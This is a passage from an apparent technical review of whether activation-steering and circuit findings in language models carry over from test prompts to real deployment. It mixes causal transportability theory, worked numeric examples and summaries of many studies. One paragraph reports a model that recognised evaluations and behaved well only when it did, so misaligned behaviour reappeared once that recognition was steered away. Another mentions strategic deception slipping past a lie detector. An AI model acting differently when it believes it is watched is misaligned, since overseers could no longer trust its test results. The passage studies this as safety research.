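Researchers therefore group contexts under coarse labels, such as short question or long document, and measure the effect for each label. These labels behave like language skill in Pearl and Bareinboim's example, where skill stood in for age. Let M be the label. It depends on the context, but holding it fixed doesn't hold the context fixed, so the path S → C → H → R → Y stays open. The result for contexts with label m is

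P*(y | do(x), m) = Σ_c P(y | do(x), c) P*(c | m)

For a given label, the intervention has the same effect on real inputs as in the testbed if all contexts with that label respond alike, or if the label covers the same mix of contexts in both settings. The model's architecture doesn't guarantee either condition.

Suppose a vector has an effect of 0.60 on short questions with lettered options and no effect on those without. In a testbed where two-thirds of the short questions have options, the average effect is 0.40. Users don't supply options, so the effect on their short questions is zero.

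This also makes the criticism of model editing more precise. Someone who edits a fact using one sentence and then relies on the edit everywhere is assuming that "asks about this fact" is an S-admissible label. If the edited weights haven't changed since the test, a failure on a new prompt means that contexts with this label don't all respond to the edit in the same way. Joshi and colleagues are right that this assumption usually goes unexamined, but "predictable" is too strong, because the diagram shows only that such failures can happen, not which prompts will fail.

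### Bounds for contexts that nobody tested

Even without full overlap, a researcher can work out how far off the average could be. In an invented example, steering raises the rate of some behaviour by 0.40 on short questions and by 0.05 on long documents. Assume for now that both effects carry over. In deployment, 30 percent of contexts are short questions, 40 percent are long documents, and 30 percent are agent turns, where the model chooses its next action after using a tool. Nobody has tested agent turns. If e is the effect on them, the average effect is

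0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × e = 0.14 + 0.30e

A rate cannot rise or fall by more than 1, so e lies between −1 and 1, and the average lies between −0.16 and 0.44. The tests so far therefore don't establish that steering raises the behaviour overall.

Observing the unsteered model narrows this range. If it shows the behaviour on 20 percent of agent turns, steering can lower the rate there by at most 0.2 and raise it by at most 0.8. The average effect is then between 0.08 and 0.38, so it must be positive. This observation requires only logs of ordinary use and someone to score them.

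| What the researcher knows about agent turns | Effect on agent turns | Average effect in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 to 1 | −0.16 to 0.44 |
| The unsteered rate is 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| The unsteered rate is 0.2, and steering never lowers it | 0 to 0.8 | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| A rough test puts the effect between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

The assumption in the third row is risky because steering can backfire, as Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector did on two-option questions. A rough test on agent turns narrows the range far more than either row above it.

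*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) splits a medical effect into covered and uncovered parts in the same way. It uses a trial that sent people text messages offering either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or walk-in testing. Among men, 53 percent of those offered kits took a test within six weeks, compared with 21 percent of those offered walk-in testing. The researchers set aside the data on women and tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57 percent of patients were women.

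One option was to report the effect for men only, but the clinic would still have to decide what to offer women. Another was to leave gender out of the analysis, which applies the men's results to women. Zivich and colleagues preferred to add a range of plausible values for women, based on outside knowledge. They note that both simpler options are special cases of this method, with the adjustment for women set to zero. Their method gave accurate answers when they chose the outside knowledge well, and neither simpler option did. In the steering example, leaving out agent turns gives 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20, which is correct only if the deployment has no agent turns or if steering has the same average effect on them as on the other turns.

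Another way to get a range is to limit how far the target may differ from the source. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, object that the standard theory gives a yes-or-no answer for each effect, with nothing further when the answer is no, and that its formulas can't be used without data from the target. In their method, the researcher states which mechanisms may differ and by how much, and gets an interval that holds for every target within that distance. In their tests, the intervals contained the true effect once the allowed distance was large enough, though some of the general intervals were too wide to be useful. Their algorithm handles linear models with additive noise, so it doesn't yet apply to a language model.

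The ranges in the steering example also depend on the two measured effects. If the testbed's short questions had lettered options and steering has no effect on real short questions, the known part of the average effect falls from 0.14 to 0.02. With an unsteered rate of 0.2 on agent turns, the average effect then lies between −0.04 and 0.26, so the earlier range could have missed the true value.

### Changes to the model, the sampling and the tools

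Deployed systems often differ from the tested one in more than their prompts. Each difference adds an S-node:

- **Weights.** If the company fine-tunes the model, or compresses it by storing its weights less precisely, S-nodes point to H and R.
- **Sampling.** A different rule for picking tokens puts an S-node on R.
- **Scoring.** A different judge puts an S-node on Y.
- **Tools.** Tool results are part of the context, so new tools are already covered by the S-node on C. But if the score depends on what a tool then does, such as whether an email goes out, an S-node also points to Y.

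An S-node on H, R or Y has a path to the score that does not pass through C, so holding the context fixed does not block it. Even a testbed that contained every real context would measure the wrong effect.

A change in sampling is the easiest of these to work out, because engineers know the sampling rule. Suppose a reply begins with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and steering raises the difference between their logits ("Sorry" minus "Sure") from −0.5 to 0.5. If the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of "Sorry" rises from 0.38 to 0.62. If it always picks the most likely token, the chance rises from 0 to 1. If steering instead raised the difference from 1 to 2, the chance would rise from 0.73 to 0.88 under the first rule and stay at 1 under the second. A researcher who has stored the logits can redo this calculation for a single token, but has to run the model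 again for a long reply.

Findings are harder to transfer when the weights change. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies applying a finding from one model to another. He lists five ways two models might correspond. Their components might do the same job, sit in similar positions, emerge at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

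To see how far such correspondences hold, Trott compared nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small models. The runs of each size used the same data but started from different random weights. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token, where a head is a component that moves information between tokens. These heads emerged at about the same stage in every run, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied more. A steering vector may therefore not transfer to a separately trained model, because the vector only has meaning at a particular layer and in a particular model's coordinates, and the other model may do the same job elsewhere. A compressed copy of the tested model should stay much closer to the original, but how close has to be measured.

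### When the score itself changes

An S-node cannot represent a switch from one variable to another. The probability of an answer letter and a rating of free text are different outcomes, so an intervention's effects on them are different quantities, even in the same model with the same users, and reweighting contexts cannot convert one effect into the other.

If a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease, researchers can measure cholesterol instead, which is cheaper. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. Cholesterol is a plausible surrogate because it lies on the causal path from the drug to the disease. The probability of an answer letter doesn't lie on the causal path to a free-text reply, because the model computes the two in separate runs, on prompts that differ in whether they include the options. A vector may therefore change one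 without changing the other, as Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector did. Before using letter scores as a surrogate, a researcher would have to measure both outcomes for many vectors and find that they change together.

### Conversation history

The formula for the full context assumes that the intervention does not change the context, which is true of a single exchange. In a conversation, the second context contains the model's first reply, which steering has already altered, and the user's response to it. The path X → first reply → second context makes the second context a variable that the treatment affects, like the cholesterol level. The right weights are then P*(c | do(x)), how common each context would be under steering. Logs of the unsteered model only show how common each context is without it.

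Suppose a steered model refuses the second request 90 percent of the time if it refused the first, and 50 percent if it answered the first. In logs of the unsteered model, 10 percent of first requests end in refusal. Weighting by that figure gives an estimated second-turn refusal rate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. But if steering raises first-turn refusals to 60 percent, the true rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

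A researcher could build the right weights in stages, by taking opening messages from logs, generating the first reply with the steered model, and estimating from logs how users respond to such a reply. But the architecture guarantees nothing about the users' responses, because people produce them. If paid testers or a second model play the user, their responses need their own S-node. Overlap can also fail again, because the logs contain few reactions to replies that the unsteered model rarely gives.

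### Whether good proxy tasks are enough

Some researchers doubt that this theory is necessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now judge their methods by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for an important goal. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would make the researcher believe they had made progress toward the real goal.

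Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool that breaks activations into interpretable features, did no better than simple steering.

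Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They want researchers to show that their data single out the right internal feature. For instance, researchers can't separate sentiment from topic using texts in which the two always change together. Without such a guarantee, they argue, a method may work in the laboratory and fail elsewhere for reasons nobody can explain.

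How much this matters in the Anthropic case depends on the question. The steered tests show directly whether the model can misbehave on those tests, because source and target are the same. Estimating how often it would misbehave with real users, when it suspects no test, requires transport. It also requires that the vector removed only the model's recognition of tests. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause the bad behaviour itself. They doubt that it did but call this an important possibility to check.

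Both sides cite the same failure. Nanda and colleagues expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on new kinds of data, but when they tested this, the classifiers mostly didn't. Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that don't determine which features should generalise. But they offer this explanation after seeing the result, and they leave testing their framework's predictions in advance to future work.

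A survey from the causal camp also suggests that researchers overstate their results. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels: what is correlated with what, what changes under an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular run. Under human supervision, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 percent of the claims it could score, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. Typically, researchers change some components, see the behaviour change, and then call those components "the circuit", which implies that no others could produce the behaviour.

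That figure is uncertain. It falls to 47 percent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count, and to 41.9 percent when the same model repeats the task with a fixed prompt. The scoring also treated hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they had no hedge. Ratings of claim strength from seven language models agreed only moderately, below the threshold the researchers had set beforehand. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The result is even weaker evidence about transport, because the scoring compares a claim with the type of method behind it and doesn't account for how many kinds of prompt each study used.

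Nanda and colleagues already accept much of the criticism. They warn that optimising too hard for a proxy means learning its quirks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark full of them and miss strategic deception. They tell researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of their post, makes the same point.

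The pragmatists are right that researchers must rely mostly on measurement to judge interventions meant for deployment. Under the theory, an effect can be transported only between identical contexts, which hardly ever recur, and researchers could not narrow the range of 0.08 to 0.38 in the invented example by reasoning from the architecture. But the diagram helps them decide what to measure. A proxy task made up equally of short questions and long documents would show an effect of 0.225, and a researcher who saw only that number would have no reason to test agent turns.

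## What a fitted direction picks up from its training prompts

A selection diagram allows a steering vector to have a different effect in every context, but it doesn't explain why a fixed vector added to a fixed network would. The effect varies because the layers after the intervention are not linear. Suppose a later component outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. The prompt determines the component's input before steering. If steering adds 1 to that input, the output stays at 0 when the input was 0, but rises from 0 to 1 when the input was 1.

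Adding a small vector αv to an activation changes the output logits by approximately αJ(x)v. The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix of how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation, and it depends on both the weights and the prompt x. Scoring v on templated prompts therefore measures its effect under the Jacobians of those prompts, and real inputs may have different ones.

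### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. On templated prompts, the behaviour score rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate and doesn't depend on the second. Adding either (1, 0) or (1, −2) then raises the score by 1, so no test on templates can distinguish them. If the score on real inputs also rises by 0.5 for each unit of the second coordinate, adding (1, 0) still raises it by 1, but adding (1, −2) has no effect.

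In statistics, a quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable. Their proof uses the null space of the Jacobian, the set of directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding any such direction to v does not affect the approximate change in the logits, so infinitely many vectors produce the same approximate change. In the example, (0, −2) lies in the null space on templates but not on real inputs.

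They tested the idea on five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts, then added random directions at right angles to v and had classifiers score the replies to 100 new prompts. They measured the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated the scores as equivalent if d was below 0.2. With ten random directions per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

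They also extracted a second vector by taking the direction along which the activations varied most. They compared it with v by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27 for every trait. A small d is only weak evidence, because d would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much.

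A comparison of raw logits suggests that the added directions were mostly not in the null space. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction as long as v moved the logits about as far as steering did (41 against 44 for formality, and 118 against 113 for truthfulness), so the output changed in ways the trait classifiers didn't detect. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length lie √2 lengths apart, so geometry alone predicts that adding a direction will move the logits about 0.71 times as far as replacing v. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that some directions matter less than others.

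They repeated the comparison on new topics and genres to test whether the equivalence depends on the prompts. Most differences stayed small, so they conclude that the equivalence persisted. For truthfulness and agreeableness, however, d reached about 0.7 even on the original kind of prompt, more than three times their threshold. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise should if anything make d smaller, because it increases the standard deviation by which the difference is divided. The vectors for these two traits may not have been equivalent to begin with.

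If several vectors have the same effect on every prompt, they all transfer or all fail, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Non-uniqueness alone therefore doesn't predict that a vector will fail on new prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limit "representational, not functional", because it undermines the claim that v is the model's own representation of, say, truthfulness, but not the use of v for steering. The risk comes from vectors that have the same effect on the fitting prompts but different effects elsewhere. Similarly, the two models of New York in Bareinboim and Pearl's proof matched on all the available data but gave different answers for the target. A larger set of templated prompts would not show which of these vectors to choose.

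Even within the testbed, steering vectors with similar average effects can point in different directions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) fitted vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven kinds of training prompt. The prompts differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors fitted on the same questions but with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. On average, the vectors from all seven kinds of prompt moved the model toward the behaviour, and no kind was clearly more effective than the others.

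The first author's master's thesis, Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compares the vectors question by question. They tended to succeed on the same behaviours, but often not on the same questions. Results for the vectors fitted with worked examples alone were negatively correlated with those for many of the others. Replacing one vector with another can therefore change which prompts steering works on, even if the average stays the same. The experiment tested all seven kinds of vector in the same format, so it doesn't show whether their averages would stay equal on other inputs.

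### Where the activation starts

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated an activation through a full circle at constant length, passed every point on the circle through several later layers, and measured how fast the output moved. Where the output moves slowly, the layers compress the space and absorb small changes, forming what they call a basin. Where it moves fast, the layers push neighbouring points apart and form a barrier.

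In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two activations from real text were typically in separate basins with a barrier between them, while two artificial activations with similar statistics typically shared one basin. Depending on the model, a real pair had a higher barrier than an artificial pair 94 to 99.6 percent of the time.

If later layers absorb small changes, a steering vector has to move the activation across the barrier between two basins to have much effect. For example, if the barrier is at 0 and the vector adds 2 to every activation, an activation that starts at −1 ends at 1, in the next basin. One that starts at −3 only reaches −1, still in its original basin, so later layers undo most of the change. A strength tuned on templates that start near −1 would therefore fail on inputs that start near −3.

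Refusal appears to work this way in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and another for complying. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved one activation at the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for the following tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. This example uses a single harmless request, so it doesn't show how often the intervention succeeds.

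They ran a larger test on switching from English to Chinese. The vector was the average activation on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia. They tuned one fixed strength on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia and compared it with setting the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation lands at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the share of steered activations for which the model's most likely next token was Chinese, for 10,000 activations from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages.

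| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Set for each activation from its basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each activation, found by search | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Adjusting the strength to the starting point gained 1.0 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3.1 points on other pages. This fits the idea that a tuned strength suits the text used for tuning. But the tuned strength also did better on the other pages than on Wikipedia, so changing the text didn't harm steering overall. Some activations, mostly in the middle of a word, didn't produce a Chinese token at any strength. The test scores only one token per activation, so it doesn't show how a long steered reply would read.

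### How steering compares with the model's own changes

A steering vector would be more likely to work in new contexts if it recreated a change the model makes by itself, because later layers would process the result like any other activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether successful vectors do this. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled version kept the same words but paired them wrongly. The natural change, which the model makes when the examples are correct, is the difference between the last-token activations on the correct and shuffled prompts.

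One experiment built a steering vector by averaging the output of selected attention heads over 45 correct prompts, to test whether it could restore the right answer on 64 new shuffled prompts. A second intervention copied the activation from the matching correct prompt. Each score below is the average gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, as a share of the gain from copying activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

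| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Copy it at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the vector at its tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The tuned vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It changed the answer without recreating the activation the model reaches when it does the task. The null-space argument relies on an approximation for small changes, so it doesn't apply to vectors this long.

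The vector's direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other directions of equal length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, a random direction scored 0.18, but a vector for a different task and two other directions computed from prompts scored between 0.61 and 0.67. All three scored higher than the vector for the correct task, so success on these prompts is poor evidence that Qwen's vector encodes the task it came from.

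Shih and colleagues contrast this with an edit that the model uses in its computation. They fine-tuned a 7B model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They changed the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed value in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for control edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

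An edit like this adapts to later context, but the large steering vectors did not adapt this way. When the researchers relabelled the answers to a task without changing the task itself, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. This suggests that part of the vector favours particular words seen during fitting, which would be the wrong words in another setting.

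These experiments cover one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. A vector of natural size is sometimes strong enough to steer a model. The untuned Chinese vector was just the difference between two averages of real activations, and it produced Chinese 59 percent of the time.

### Whether the model uses the same mechanism on other prompts

The effect of an intervention also depends on which later components use the activation. The indirect-object sentences have been the main test case. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for them in GPT-2 small, a set of attention heads and connections that accounts for most of the model's performance on them. They described it as a procedure that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one left.

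In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences on which that procedure should fail because both names occur twice. In one example, John and Mary visit a store, a short added clause describes Mary as happy, and the model has to name the person to whom John then gives a drink. GPT-2 small still preferred Mary, though less strongly. They then tested the circuit alone, replacing the signals on every connection outside it with averages. The table shows the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

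| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model because the test removed the paths that carried information about the repeated "Mary". The circuit could then detect only the repetition of "John", so it discarded that name and got the right answer as an artefact of the test. Removing those paths is itself an intervention fitted on templates. It reduced the model's preference for the right name by a tenth on the original sentences, but on the new ones it removed information that the model was using.

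Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit on each new kind of sentence and found all the original heads again, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. They take this as evidence that the circuit generalises well. It does show that the model reuses the circuit's parts, but predictions of the model's preference based on the original circuit would have been off by a factor of 2.6 on the longest sentences.

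Even the reused parts may receive different input. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and identified the signals between components, which are the small parts of activations that cause a head to attend to a particular token. The circuits fell into two groups in GPT-2 small, according to which name came first, and into smaller groups in Pythia 160M, according to the wording of the template.

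One GPT-2 head that copies the answer to the output appears in both groups, but the signals it receives in the two groups have a negative cosine similarity. Earlier heads seem to mark the right name as the second item in a pair when it comes second, and to rely on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive at best. In the multilingual model mGPT, Franco and colleagues found components shared across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but the signals were often specific to one language.

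This could be one reason steering backfires. A direction fitted on sentences with one name order might reach the right head in the other order but push it the wrong way. Averaging over both orders, as Wang and colleagues' testbed does, would hide the difference. This remains a conjecture because Franco and colleagues did not steer the model on one group with signals from the other. The evidence also comes from a single task in small models.

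### Predicting reliability from the fitting data

Researchers can get some warning of unreliable steering from the activations used to compute the vector. For question i, let dᵢ be the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer, so that v is the average of the dᵢ. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between v and these differences:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

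Separability describes how far apart the two clouds of activations are, compared with how spread out each one is. Braun places every activation on the line through the two cloud averages and computes the discriminability index

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two clouds on the line and s⁺² and s⁻² their variances. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio that counts the spread in every direction, ‖v‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻), where V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the two clouds.

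In one example, two behaviours have four questions each, and activations have two coordinates. For both behaviours, the activations with the non-matching answer are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). For every question, the difference between the activations with the matching and non-matching answers has length 5.

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0), (5, 0) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4), (−3, −4) |
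| Steering vector | (4.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Cosine similarities | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Directional agreement | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Discriminability index | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 3.0 | 0.01 |

When agreement is low, the vector points away from the change needed for half the questions, so steering is likely to backfire on them. The vector is also one-ninth as long because the differences largely cancel.

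Across the 36 behaviours, Braun found that higher directional agreement and a higher discriminability index both correlated significantly with larger steering effects and with fewer questions moved the wrong way. Steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way. The share was 9.5 to 22.5 percent for the six behaviours that steering changed most and about half for the six it changed least. Among the least steerable behaviours, a trained linear classifier could still separate the activations for the two answers with little overlap, so the activations do differ between answers, but along a different direction from the steering vector.

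Agreement is linked to effect size partly because it makes the vector longer, as the example shows, and Braun adds the vector at its full length, so a longer vector pushes harder. The link with backfiring is stronger evidence, because length alone shouldn't determine whether a small push goes in the right direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability, the slope of the behaviour score against the strength of the vector, at different layers. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and directional agreement at 0.63 to 0.82. The dimensionality of the set of differences correlated much more weakly, at 0.16 to 0.39.

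These correlations could arise simply because some datasets or layers are easier to steer. Controlling for the dataset left the correlations at 0.74 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.65 for agreement, and controlling for the layer left them at 0.74 and 0.68. Controlling for the dataset lowered the rank correlations more, to 0.56 for both measures. The controls did not include vector length.

To see what the measures detect, Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. In these data, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. This supports the view that low separability means a poorly estimated direction, but the artificial data were built with a single true direction, and real activations may not have one.

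High agreement can also come from the prompt format. Braun found that adding an instruction to the fitting prompts raised agreement without clearly improving steering. A shared instruction probably adds a similar component to every difference. In the low-agreement example, adding (0, 20) to each difference raises agreement from 0.1 to 0.98, although the behaviour's contribution still varies as much across the four questions as before. Agreement scores are therefore hard to compare between prompt formats.

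All these correlations are with steering success on held-out questions in the testbed's multiple-choice format. A low score is a sign that steering may fail even in that format. Neither measure uses activations from free text or long conversations, so a high score is little evidence that steering will work there.

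## Steering vectors under new prompts, tasks and datasets

Most early studies of steering reported an average effect on held-out questions from the same testbed. Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how much the effect varies around that average and whether a vector keeps working when the prompt changes. They fitted a mean-difference vector for each of 40 datasets of two-option questions, on traits from wealth-seeking to an interest in music, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They changed the prompt only by adding an instruction. Later experiments also changed the dataset, the task, the model and the scoring method.

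### Questions steered the wrong way

Tan and colleagues scored each question by the logit of the answer that matches the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They ran the model at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the average scores, and defined steerability as the slope of that line. If the score rises steadily from −2 at the lowest strength to 4 at the highest, each unit of strength adds 2 to the score, so steerability is 2.

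Slopes computed for individual questions varied widely within every dataset. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning steering made the trait less likely. Where the typical slope was low, the questions often fell into two clusters. If half of the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, and a researcher who sees only the average might think the vector works moderately well on every question.

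Part of this variation comes from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters, but many vectors still worked better when the answer matching the target behaviour had a particular letter. For example, the favoured letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about a model's awareness of being a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes".

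A letter bias can make steering backfire. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the score through the trait and 1.5 through a push towards the letter B. The slope is then 2.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. If each letter is the matching answer equally often, the average slope is still 1, but steering lowers the score on half of the questions. Correcting for the letter preference the model has without steering doesn't help, because that shifts the score by the same amount at every strength and leaves the slope unchanged. On some datasets the letters and the yes/no wording explained much of the variation between questions, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

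A steering vector that only pushes a model towards one answer label can seem to repair an ability if the test rewards that label. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which answered "entailment" whether or not a conclusion followed. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. They built a vector to correct this, and when they applied it only to questions whose right answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose from zero to 100 percent. But on 500 questions that the model already handled well, such as whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. A similar vector, fitted and tested on ordinary English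 sentences, reduced accuracy to 35.4 percent on questions that the model had mostly got right.

In another experiment, Yuan and Vlachos had the model write out its reasoning before answering. Steering only the final answer token produced the whole improvement, while steering only the reasoning produced none, which supports the explanation that the vector pushes the model toward a label. They also conclude that no steering strength repairs one kind of question without breaking the other. Their own figures conflict with this, since they report perfect accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used.

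### Adding an instruction or rewording the template

Tan and colleagues changed the prompt by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In two tests, they fitted the vector under the ordinary system prompt and tested it with the sentence added to the user's message. In two others, they fitted it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait and tested it with a user message that did the opposite.

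Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer under the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and new prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Average steerability was lower under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of this drop, because it would equal 1 even if every effect had halved.

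Tan and colleagues therefore also defined relative steerability. For a vector v_A fitted in setting A and tested in setting B,

s_rel = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

where s is steerability and v_B is a vector fitted in setting B itself. They rescaled the vectors to a common length, so the ratio compares directions. Relative steerability shows whether refitting in the new setting would help, which is a different matter from whether the original result holds there. Suppose v_A has a slope of 2 in setting A and 0.5 in setting B, and v_B also has a slope of 0.5 in B. Relative steerability is then 1, although the effect has shrunk by three-quarters.

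Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The rank correlation between relative steerability and the gap in unsteered scores was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relationship is weak but unwelcome, because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

Rewording a template does even less damage than adding an instruction, at least for simple word tasks. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, which are directions computed from prompts with worked examples of a task and then used to make the model do the task without examples. The tests covered six models and 12 tasks, such as giving a word's plural or a country's capital. Each task had eight templates, ranging from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". In Llama 3.1 8B, nine tasks worked well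 enough to be worth transferring. Their average accuracy was 0.61 when fitting and testing used the same template and 0.56 when they used different ones. Accuracy fell by more than 0.10 only for English-to-Spanish translation, from 0.83 to 0.66. Switching between styles, for example from a question to a formula, lowered accuracy no more than switching between templates in the same style.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, and a user with a fixed vector could not choose those after seeing the results. Nadaf also found that a template's accuracy on its own prompts correlated strongly (0.80 to 0.93) with how well its vector transferred, and attributes failures to poor source templates. Task difficulty may explain part of this correlation, because both templates in a pair belong to the same task, so an easy task raises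 both accuracies. The task alone accounted for 40 to 58 percent of the variation in transfer, and the similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most about one percentage point more.

### Changing the dataset

Both of these studies tested each vector only on the trait or task it was fitted for, so they can't separate the effect of the fitting data from that of the test data. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox et al., 2026) separated the two by fitting vectors in several settings and testing each one in all the others.

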